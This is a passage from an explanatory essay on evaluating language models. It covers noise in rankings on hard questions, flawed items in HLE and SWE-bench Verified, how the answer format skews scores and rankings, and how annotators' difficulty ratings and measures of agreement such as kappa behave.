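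Random error could also produce low correlations. Suppose that models' true accuracy on hard questions follows exactly the same order as their overall scores, with an average of 15% and a standard deviation of 5 points across models. If $s$ is that standard deviation, $p$ the average accuracy and $n$ the number of hard questions, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + p(1-p)/n}}$$

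This is 0.94 with 400 hard questions but only 0.57 with 25. The models are the same in both cases, so the entire drop comes from having fewer questions.

Guessing adds to the noise. MMLU's questions have four options, so 20 models guessing at random would give about five correct answers per question. When at most three of the 20 models get a question right, they are therefore doing worse than chance. Some of these questions have a tempting wrong option, and others probably have a wrong reference answer, which would penalise the better models.

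Flawed or uninformative items can reverse a ranking. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) used results from 213 models on five benchmarks to sort the items into five groups by discrimination. Rankings from the most discriminating group had an average correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. For the least discriminating group, the correlation could be negative, meaning that models with lower overall scores tended to do better on those items. A low correlation can therefore come from bad items as well as from too few items.

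On MMLU after step 3, a set with an even mix of difficulty levels ranks the models almost exactly as the full benchmark does, with correlations of 0.976 to 0.992, but no single level's ranking has a correlation above 0.73. One possible explanation is that models' results on easy questions are almost unrelated to their results on normal ones, but this is hard to believe when the largest model has over 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Another is that the single-level rankings used far fewer questions than the mixed one. Liu and colleagues don't report how many questions each level contains, so this can't be checked from their figures.

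The study shows that MMLU's hard questions, identified using these 20 models, rank the models differently from the whole benchmark, but not that MMLU has too few hard questions, which a simple count would establish. To test whether the difference in ranking is real, researchers could split the hard questions into two random halves and rank the models on each. If the two rankings agreed with each other but not with the full benchmark's, the hard questions would be measuring something different, whereas if they disagreed with each other, the ranking on hard questions would be mostly noise.

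### Questions that current models fail

The obvious remedy for a ceiling effect is to collect questions that the best models can't answer, as HLE's organizers did. Contributors had to test each question on leading models before they could submit it. They tested questions with an image on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-match question, which requires a specific short answer, passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors needed more than 70,000 attempts to produce the roughly 13,000 questions that passed.

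This filter works well against ceiling effects, but it can't distinguish a hard question from a flawed one. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the contributor's answer. If the contributor's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong, and the question would pass. An ambiguous question can also pass, because the models may reasonably interpret it differently from the contributor.

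A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 5% of the questions people write are flawed, and that the whole panel fails 95% of the flawed questions but only 15% of the sound ones. Then the share of flawed questions among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.0475}{0.19} = 25\%$$

In this example, the filter raises the share of flawed questions from one in twenty to one in four. It passes 19% of all questions, which happens to be close to HLE's 13,000 out of 70,000 attempts. But HLE's real rates are unknown, and contributors could revise a question and try again, so there were more attempts than distinct questions.

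Human review after the filter can remove flawed questions, but HLE's organizers didn't expect reviewers to verify a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of auditing, they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. Some of those disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, and there is no comparable figure for questions that skipped the filter. The estimate is therefore consistent with the filter causing errors, but it doesn't show how many.

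A question may be flawed if strong models all give the same wrong answer. *MS-Exam-Gen* (Basit, Hanif and Shafique, 2026) used a language model to write 3,058 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis. On 55 of them, models from five different families all chose the same option instead of the reference answer. The models may be making the same mistake, or the reference answer may be wrong. No human expert has reviewed the questions, so any flaws are unconfirmed.

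The filter also puts the models in the panel at a disadvantage, so comparing them with other models is not quite fair. The panel models have already failed the questions that passed the filter, whereas an equally able model outside the panel would probably have got some of them right. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a panel model can still get some of these questions right later. For example, o1 was in the panel and scored 8.0% on the finished benchmark.

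As models improve, flawed questions matter more because they make up a growing share of the questions that seem hard. In the example above, 25% of the benchmark is flawed. If later models solve 90% of the sound questions and none of the flawed ones, 77% of the questions they still fail are flawed.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, appears to have followed this course. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the project's code, and must write a change that passes a hidden set of tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three per task, and kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, 93 developers took part.

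The sources of SWE-bench Verified's tasks limit what it can measure. All 500 tasks are in Python, and the original SWE-bench takes most of its tasks from a few projects. Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that, of the original's 2,294 tasks, 850 come from the web framework Django, 386 from the mathematics library SymPy and 229 from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. These three projects supply 64% of the tasks. Django alone supplies 37%, more than four times what it would supply if the tasks were split evenly among the projects.

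The collection method also favours short tasks. Each task starts from an issue that a programmer has already resolved with a single set of changes, so it is usually a self-contained fix. The benchmark would not include designing a new system or maintaining one for months. Models can therefore reach its ceiling while still struggling with longer projects.

By February 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had taken the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks:

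| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A model can fix the reported bug and still fail because it chose another name. In another task, the original programmer fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

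The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The 16% error rate is higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark, even though OpenAI examined only the tasks that were difficult for o3. The two reviews may have used different standards, but by OpenAI's count, bad tests caused much of the remaining difficulty.

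The best models were also solving some of the flawed tasks, apparently because they had seen the answers. The projects are public, so their code and fixes can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail that the tests required, which came from the project's later release notes. When deliberately probed, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A rise in score from 75% to 81% could therefore reflect better memory of the benchmark as well as better programming.

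OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken too.

### How difficulty changes with the models

The two-parameter model shows how much an item's failure rate depends on the panel. An item with $b = 2.25$ and $a = 1$ would be hard for a panel of models with an ability of 0, since about 90% would fail it. It would be medium for a panel at 2.25, where half would fail, and easy for a panel at 4.5, where only about 10% would.

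Basit and colleagues measured an item's difficulty as the number of models, out of 12, that got it wrong. Of the items, 53.0% were missed by at most one model and 11.6% by at least seven. The labels hardly changed when any single model was left out, and agreement on which items at least four models had missed stayed above 96%. But larger changes to the panel had a clear effect on the range of scores. The seven models that companies serve online scored within 9 points of each other, and adding five weaker models that ran on local software widened the range to 43 points.

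An evaluator can make almost any benchmark appear to have a good spread of difficulty by including weak enough models in the panel. This widens the range of scores, but most of the added range lies between strong models and weak ones, so it doesn't help someone choose between the best models.

The ranking of questions by difficulty can also change if one panel is better at mathematics and another at chemistry. Liu and colleagues' panel of 20 models included four from Alibaba's Qwen family, so any weakness shared by that family would have made some questions look harder.

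In principle, item response models solve part of this problem, because $b$ describes the item and $\theta$ describes the model. If the item response model fits, two panels should give the same difficulties apart from a shift or stretch of the scale. But the usual assumption that models differ in a single ability fails when panels have different strengths. The panel also has to include models that pass the item and models that fail it. If every model passes, the data show only that $b$ is low, and if every model fails, only that it is high.

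Every model in the panel had initially failed HLE's exact-match questions, so the filter put them all in one category, hard, and gave no way to order them by difficulty. Less than two years after HLE's release, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about three quarters of the whole benchmark correctly with tools. Most of the questions are now easy for the best models, though their text and reference answers did not need to change. A team that wants equal numbers of easy and hard items therefore has to specify which models it means and recheck the failure rates when better ones come out.

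## Skew in question format

A question's difficulty depends partly on its answer format. A chemistry question is usually easier with four options than with a blank space, because the model can compare the options or guess. A benchmark's mix of formats therefore affects its scores even when its subjects are well balanced.

### Three formats

In a multiple-choice item, the model receives a question and a list of options and must output the letter of the correct one. A program compares that letter with the answer key. Test writers call the wrong options distractors.

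In an exact-match short-answer item, the model is given only the question and must produce a number, a name or a short phrase. A program compares the response with the reference answer, and often has to recognise different ways of writing the same answer. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of US contest mathematics problems, uses a checker that first cleans up the text and then tests whether the two expressions are mathematically equal.

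An open-ended item requires a longer response, such as an explanation, a summary or a computer program, and many responses can be right. For a program, the evaluator can run tests. For prose, a person or another AI model has to judge the response, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about long audio recordings, gives each essential criterion a weight of 1 and each supporting detail a weight of 0.5, and uses several judge models to grade every response.

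Most questions have many correct responses if one counts every paraphrase. Multiple choice reduces them to one letter, and short-answer items with numerical answers come close to that, so a program can grade either format at almost no cost. Open-ended prose takes far more work to grade. Human graders in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) took more than a minute per model response on average, even with the reference answer in front of them. At that rate, grading 50 models on 1,000 questions would take over 800 hours.

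Cost helps explain why exact matching is so common. Some benchmarks use only one format. For example, all 837 items in *TRIP-Evaluate*, a 2026 transportation benchmark, are four-option multiple-choice questions.

### What guessing adds

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random from $m$ options on the rest. Its score will be about

$$\text{observed} = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

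The mix of question formats can change a model's score even when its ability stays the same. Suppose a model can answer half the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 62.5% on four-option questions but 50% on short-answer questions, where a random guess is almost never right. If four-option questions make up 80% of a benchmark and short-answer questions the rest, the model scores 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 60%. If four-option questions make up only 20%, it scores 52.5%.

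Guessing also brings models closer together. If one model knows 50% of the answers and another knows 60%, they score 62.5% and 70% on four-option questions, so a ten-point gap in knowledge becomes a gap of 7.5 points. Evaluators can reverse the formula to estimate $k$ from the observed score:

$$k = \frac{\text{observed} - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

This correction is too small if the options help in ways other than lucky guessing, and they seem to. Yue and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the same contest problems with and without five options. It solved 64.2% without them, so random guessing on the rest should have raised its score to about 71%. It scored about 80%, so it got roughly 44% of the remaining problems right instead of the 20% expected from luck.

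One likely reason is that the options help a model catch its own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically first solve a multiple-choice question as if it had no options. If their result isn't on the list, they try again or examine each option in turn. A short-answer question has no list that could reveal an arithmetic slip in this way.

Yue and colleagues also shuffled the options into five different orders and gave credit only if the model was right every time. Random guessing would earn credit on about one problem in 3,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored higher than it had with short answers.

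*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared how models scored when they chose from a list of options and when they wrote code to compute the answer. Models scored 12 to 39 points higher with options, even after a correction for guessing and with computed answers counted as right if they were within 20% of the reference. The gap varied with the model and with whether the comparison included questions with faulty answer keys.

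### Rankings without the options

These effects would matter less for choosing between models if they raised every score equally. Chandak and colleagues tested whether they do by removing the options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered in its own words, and a second model, the matcher, compared the response with the reference answer. In this method, which they call answer matching, the matcher only has to check whether the response means the same as the reference answer, not whether it is true.

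Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. For example, "which of these is a noble gas?" has several right answers once the options are removed. The study therefore kept only questions that two people both judged to be specific enough and to have a single answer. That left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. The study compared the two formats on these same questions, so differences in content can't explain the results.

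Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, and the best model got 60%. The rankings of the 17 models also changed. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout in the GPQA Diamond ranking, while some small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models rose because developers had tuned them for conversation. Some of the changes are statistically significant, but a score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of over four points, so the smaller changes on GPQA Diamond could be due to chance.

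Removing the answer options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers to news questions, with one answer in each pair given with options and the other without. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them, but the models ranked the same in both formats, regardless of which of two graders marked the free responses.

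For questions about images, the agreement between formats depends on the dataset. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ranked models on three datasets with and without answer options. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

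| Dataset | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (if there are no ties) |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (general knowledge) | 0.09 | about 55% |
| HRBench-4K (high-resolution images) | 0.52 | about 76% |
| V*Bench (high-resolution images) | 0.67 | about 83% |

The study used seven models, and tau has a standard deviation of about 0.32 for two unrelated rankings of that many models. The A-OKVQA result is therefore what would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated, but the differences between the three datasets could partly be noise.

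Prompt formatting may also explain the A-OKVQA result. Three of the models gained more than 40 points on that dataset when the researchers changed how the prompt labelled and separated the options. If the comparison used the dataset's standard prompt, those models may have ranked low on multiple choice because of that prompt's formatting.

### When options lower the score

Multiple choice can lower scores on safety questions, although the guessing formula implies that it always raises them. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the 50 questions from MMLU, the models scored 9.2 points higher with options (85.4%) than without (76.2%). On 70 questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated views, they scored 19.6 points lower with options, avoiding sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice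 responses and 53.3% of open-ended ones.

The sycophancy gap ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best model was different in each format.

| Model | Non-sycophantic, multiple choice | Non-sycophantic, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

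GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points on multiple choice and trails by 15 on open-ended questions. With only 70 questions, each gap is a little under two standard errors if we treat the models' results as independent. The 30-point swing between formats is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

Gringras suggests that the difference may arise because the multiple-choice version shows the model a ready-made sycophantic answer, while in the open-ended version the model has to write its own. But the scoring also differed, since a program read the multiple-choice letters and a judge model graded the open-ended responses. A lenient judge would produce the same pattern, so the 19.6-point difference measures the combined effect of format and scoring.

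Three of the 50 MMLU questions referred to their answer options, which the open-ended version didn't show. Excluding those three reduced the MMLU gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 when the models answered directly.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Averages can hide how often the two formats give different results for the same question. Huang and colleagues posed 1,080 questions in both formats and analysed the results of five commercial models in detail. They counted an open-ended response as a pass if it earned at least 80% of the rubric's credit and as a failure if it earned at most 20%.

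| Result | Share of question–model pairs |
|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 21% |
| Wrong in both formats | 15% |
| Right only in multiple choice | 19% |
| Right only in open-ended form | 6% |
| Partial credit in open-ended form | about 39% |

The models failed 34% of the pairs in open-ended form but got more than half of those right as multiple choice. With four options, random guessing would get only a quarter of them right.

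The gap was widest for questions about when something happens. One question asked when a customer testimonial starts, and all five models picked the right time, 08:12, from the options. Without options, none of them gave that time, and two quoted the speaker's opening words but put them at the wrong moment. The open-ended version required a time within five seconds of the correct one, whereas the multiple-choice version only required telling 08:12 from three other times, so the formats tested different levels of precision as well as different skills.

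In the 6% of cases where a model answered correctly in its own words but then chose the wrong option, the options could have misled it. When asked for the main point of a recording, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four then chose a distractor that was more dramatic than the right answer.

The format also changed which model came first. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus had the highest multiple-choice accuracy, at 74.6%. Gemini 3 Flash came fourth with 66.3%, but led the open-ended scoring by 54.6% to 50.8%.

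### Cues in the options

Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer even to someone who hasn't read the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model on the options alone and tested it on items it had not seen. It answered 39% of MMLU questions correctly, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and a chance rate of 10%, it got 41%, so the extra distractors did not lower this model's accuracy.

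*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that such results exaggerate the problem. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer it correctly, which takes knowledge.

To separate the two, they had three models answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. They counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this reduced the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

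Chandak and colleagues measure how much information a model can get from the options when it is trained to exploit them, and they acknowledge that a model which also sees the question may not use that information. Balepur and colleagues measure how often strong models answer correctly from the options without recovering the question. When they removed the items with shortcuts, the ranking of ten models did not change, so there is little evidence that shortcuts distort comparisons between strong models. But a model that reconstructs the question from the options still gets help that a user who types an ordinary question doesn't provide.

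Badly written items had a larger effect on rankings. When Balepur and colleagues removed every item with two or more writing errors, some models moved by two places, and the ranking changed more than when they removed the same number of items at random. They also found that 17% of MMLU-Pro items had implausible distractors, compared with 7% in MMLU, and 22% had more than one right answer, compared with 10%. These rates are rough, because models flagged the items and agreed only moderately with human annotators. But they show why $m$ in the guessing formula can mislead, because a model that can rule out six of ten options is effectively guessing among four.

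### The position and length of the right answer

A model can also score points on a benchmark by following a fixed habit. If the right answer is C in 40% of the items, a model that always picks C scores 40% without reading the questions. If the right answer is the longest option in half of them, always picking the longest scores 50%. Correct options can easily be longer, because question writers add qualifications to make them strictly true.

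Gong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIP-Evaluate*, set explicit rules against both patterns. They keep the right answers roughly evenly spread over A, B, C and D, and limit the ratio between the longest and shortest option:

$$r = \frac{\text{length of the longest option}}{\text{length of the shortest option}} \le 1.25$$

Options of 40 and 50 characters would pass, but options of 40 and 60 would not. A length ratio of up to 1.35 between the longest and shortest options is acceptable if the right answer isn't the longest and the shortest option isn't obviously careless. Each distractor must also contain one identifiable error, such as a missing condition, so that a model can't easily rule it out.

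The length rule limits how much longer the right answer can be, but not how often it is the longest. Every ratio could stay below 1.25 with the right answer still slightly longer in every question, so a benchmark's builders also need to count how often this happens.

Spreading the right answers evenly across the option letters stops a model from raising its overall score by favouring one letter, but this bias can still affect its answers to individual questions. Evaluators can control for it by asking each question several times with the options in different positions, as Rosenthal and colleagues did.

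### Subject gaps that are format gaps

Question formats are rarely spread evenly across subjects. Mathematics suits short-answer questions, while history questions often need multiple-choice options to ensure there is only one right answer. A difference between a model's scores in two subjects can therefore come from the formats.

Suppose a model knows half the answers in history and half in chemistry. In history, 90% of the items are multiple choice with four options and 10% require short answers, and in chemistry the proportions are reversed. If the model guesses at random on the multiple-choice items it doesn't know, it scores 61.25% in history and 51.25% in chemistry, a ten-point gap even though it knows the two subjects equally well.

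Comparing the subjects within one format would reveal the mistake, because the model scores 62.5% on multiple choice and 50% on short answers in both subjects. But that comparison requires items of both formats in both subjects. If every history item were multiple choice and every chemistry item were short answer, no reweighting could separate the effect of subject from the effect of format, and the builders would have to write new items or convert old ones.

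Format is easier to change than subject because questions can often be converted. A team can delete the options from a history question, but can't turn it into a chemistry question. However, fixing a format imbalance this way can create a subject imbalance. Chandak and colleagues dropped the questions that didn't work without options, which removed more than half of the total. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics, where questions more often had a single answer.

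Format can also be tied to difficulty. In HARP, only four of the six difficulty levels have multiple-choice problems, so comparing all multiple-choice problems with all short-answer problems would mix the effects of format and difficulty. Yue and colleagues avoided this by comparing formats only on problems available in both.

Quality checks can strengthen the link between format and difficulty. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) used language models to write school test items. The share of fill-in-the-blank items that passed its checks ranged from 69.8% to 94.8% across grades, while for the two formats with fixed options it varied by less than three percentage points. Discarding every failed item would leave proportionally fewer fill-in-the-blank items in some grades than in others.

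Even within one subject, comparing formats is hard if each has its own questions. *EduArt* (2026) tested 12 models on 871 art history items in seven formats, and for ten of them the best and worst formats were more than 50 points apart. In a regression, the odds of success on error-finding items were 0.045 times the odds on single-answer multiple choice. A model that gets 80% of the multiple-choice items right would therefore get about 15% of the error-finding items right. But the two formats used different questions, so the gap could also reflect harder material.

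*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tests models on Scrum, a method of managing software projects, with 32 questions in each format. Models averaged 87.5% on true/false questions and about 94% on single-answer multiple choice, although a random guess is right half the time on true/false and less often on multiple choice. The true/false questions were therefore probably harder in some other way, such as depending on a single word.

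### Reproducible scores and grader errors

The best argument for multiple choice is that anyone can reproduce the score. Two teams with the same responses and the same answer key will get the same result, even years apart. A model grader can make mistakes, and a company that runs one as an online service can change or withdraw it.

A simple formula helps to weigh these mistakes against the effect of guessing. Suppose a model answers a share $q$ of open-ended questions correctly, and the grader accepts a share $f$ of the wrong answers and rejects a share $g$ of the right ones. The score is then

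$$\text{observed} = q(1-g) + (1-q)f$$

With $g = 0$ and $f = 1/m$, this is the guessing formula. A four-option question therefore affects scores in the same way as a grader that accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Even a fairly careless grader, with 5% errors of each kind, shrinks score gaps less than guessing does. It would turn a true ten-point gap into nine points, compared with 7.5 for guessing among four options.

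The comparison assumes that the grader makes the same errors for every model. A grader that favoured one developer's writing style could change the ranking, whereas purely random guessing would not, on average. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, where the grader came from the same family as some of the models it scored.

Graders are much more reliable when they see a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program's grading using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it compared responses with the reference answer, but only 0.72 when it judged them without it. Multiple-choice results scored only 0.26, mostly because the model under test picked the right option on problems it couldn't solve without seeing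 the options. On the MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions, recent models given the reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did.

Questions without a short reference answer are harder to grade. Gringras had GPT-5.2 rescore 200 responses from a larger safety study. Its agreement with the original scores was high on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.95. Kappa was 0.49 on the benchmark originally scored by a judge model, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. This result rests on only about 50 responses, but it suggests that two model graders can disagree often when the criterion is a matter of judgement.

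Multiple-choice results are also less reproducible unless evaluators fix the exact prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 ways of laying out the same options, changing only the labels and punctuation, such as "A." or "(a)". On A-OKVQA, one model went from second-to-last to first between two layouts, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points. Part of the cause is how models split text into pieces called tokens. Some treat "(A" as a single token, so the prompt never contains the separate token "A" that they are supposed to output.

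Answer matching can be almost as repeatable as multiple choice if evaluators use a matcher that anyone can download, keep the same version and turn off random sampling. Chandak and colleagues found that three such matchers gave very similar rankings, and that a small one with four billion parameters agreed closely with human graders. Answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

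Reproducibility and cost are therefore no longer strong reasons to prefer multiple choice for factual questions with one short answer. The case against multiple choice is weaker for questions with several right answers, and for summaries and translations, where matching doesn't apply. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving several vague answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that does well only with the matcher would look suspicious.

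## Difficulty ratings and why annotators disagree

Nobody knows an item's failure rate until a group of people or models has tried it, so benchmark builders who want a certain mix of difficulty levels often start by asking annotators how hard each item looks. These ratings are quick to collect, but annotators often disagree, partly because "hard" can mean several things.

### What a rater is rating

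A rater might judge a question's difficulty by how many steps the solution has, how rare the required knowledge is, how long the solution takes, or how likely a particular person is to fail. These criteria can lead to very different ratings for the same question.

| | Multiply 48,317 by 90,264 on paper | Name the architect of a small-town railway station |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Many | One |
| Rare knowledge | None | Very rare |
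| Time | Several minutes | Seconds |
| Who fails | Some adults, through slips | Nearly everyone outside the town |

A rater who counts steps or minutes will call the multiplication harder, while one who thinks about knowledge or failure will choose the architect.

Published benchmarks also define difficulty differently. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) presents IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and defines difficulty by the steps needed to answer. An easy item takes one step, a medium item requires a calculation or several clauses of a rule, and a hard item involves several regulations or complex arithmetic. In *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?* (Javaji and Zhu, 2024), students rated scientific statements mainly by their wording. Statements with a formula or a named law are intermediate, and those with a major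 theorem or theory are advanced.

Some exam boards use the Angoff method to set pass marks. As *The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* explains, each judge estimates what percentage of borderline candidates, those who only just deserve to pass, would answer an item correctly. This makes the judges think about the same kind of person. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which Claude Opus 4.7 rated each task twice, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. On the scale for language models, 10 meant very easy, so anyone who assumed that higher numbers meant harder tasks would read the ratings backwards.

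### QuantumBench

*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) has 769 eight-option multiple-choice questions about quantum science, taken from 15 university courses and textbooks. They cover nine fields, from nuclear physics (18 questions) to quantum mechanics (212). About 75% require algebra, 19% require a numerical calculation and the other 50 questions test concepts. The team sorted questions into fields by content instead of by course, which raised the number in quantum mechanics from 135 to 212.

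Three of the authors, all researchers in quantum science, rated the questions on two separate scales.

| Level | Difficulty | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is immediate | Non-specialists understand the question |
| 2 | The method is obvious and the calculation simple | People who have studied physics understand it |
| 3 | The method comes to mind quickly, but the steps are somewhat tedious | Readers of technical texts in the field understand it |
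| 4 | The method takes some thought, or is obvious but very tedious | Only researchers in the field understand it |
| 5 | The method is hard to find | – |

With two scales, a rater can record that a question needs specialist knowledge but is easy for anyone who has it. But level 4 of the difficulty scale still covers both short problems that need a clever idea and routine calculations that fill three pages. A model that calculates reliably but rarely produces original ideas could do well on the calculations and badly on the short problems.

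The raters could skip questions outside their areas, and each final label was the median of the ratings. Some labels may therefore come from only one or two people. Minami and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how well the raters agreed.

No question received a final label of 5 for difficulty or 4 for expertise, and the average difficulty was 2.68. The sources largely explain this, since teachers wrote the questions for students who were supposed to understand and solve them. But taking the median can also empty the top level. Suppose each of three raters gives a 5 to 10% of the questions, and they choose these questions independently. The median is 5 only when at least two of them choose the same question, which happens for

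$$0.1^3 + 3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 2.8\%$$

of the questions. If the raters agreed perfectly, the share would stay at 10%. The more raters disagree about which questions are hardest, the fewer questions end up at the top level, so a benchmark can appear to lack very hard questions partly because of how its builders combined the ratings.

The models' accuracy generally fell as the rated difficulty rose. However, Minami and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between levels 2 and 3, where the raters put most of the questions. They conclude that something other than difficulty causes many of the errors on these questions. Alternatively, the raters may have been unable to tell the two levels apart reliably. In either case, a team that evened out the number of questions at levels 2 and 3 would have little reason to expect a different score.

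One question rated 2 had an average accuracy of only 29.2%, which matches 14 correct answers from the 48 model configurations tested. The question is whether two measurable quantities of a rotating system, $L_x^2 + L_y^2$ and $L_z$, form a complete set of commuting observables. Roughly, this means that both can have definite values at the same time and that together these values identify the system's state. A physicist may recognise that the first quantity equals $L^2 - L_z^2$, so the pair contains the same information as $L^2$ and $L_z$, the standard textbook example.

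OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took a longer route. It correctly showed that the two quantities commute, but then wrongly cited states that share the same value of the first quantity as proof that the set was incomplete. Those states have different values of $L_z$, so the pair does tell them apart. The question is easy for someone who sees the shortcut, and the raters probably saw it. Minami and colleagues did not measure human accuracy, so it is unknown whether the question is easy for physics students.

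### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random at their observed frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

Suppose two raters, A and B, label 100 items as easy or hard and agree on 80 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

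| | Both say easy | Only A says hard | Only B says hard | Both say hard | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Mostly easy | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.375 |

In the equal mix, each rater calls half the items easy, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. In the other case, each calls 80% easy, and chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The two values of kappa are

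$$\frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60 \qquad \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

The raters could be equally careful in both cases. If each independently labels about 89% of both easy and hard items correctly, they will agree on about 80% of any set. Only the share of hard items differs, so a skew in difficulty alone lowers kappa.

The lower figure still reflects a real loss of reliability for a team that wants to pick out the hard items. B confirms 40 of the 50 items that A calls hard in the equal mix, but only 10 of 20 in the mostly easy set, even though the raters are no worse.

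The effect can be much larger in practice. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave each question in a benchmark sample a binary label unrelated to difficulty, and all three agreed on 84% of the questions. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.25, while a measure less sensitive to skewed labels gave 0.88. *SalamahBench* (2026) warns against comparing kappas between tasks with different numbers or frequencies of labels.

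Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious, although confusing easy with hard is worse than confusing easy with medium. Weighted kappa corrects this by giving each pair of labels a penalty:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater puts at level $i$ and the second at level $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The penalty $d_{ij}$ is zero when the levels match. With linear weights it is the number of levels between the two labels, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that number.

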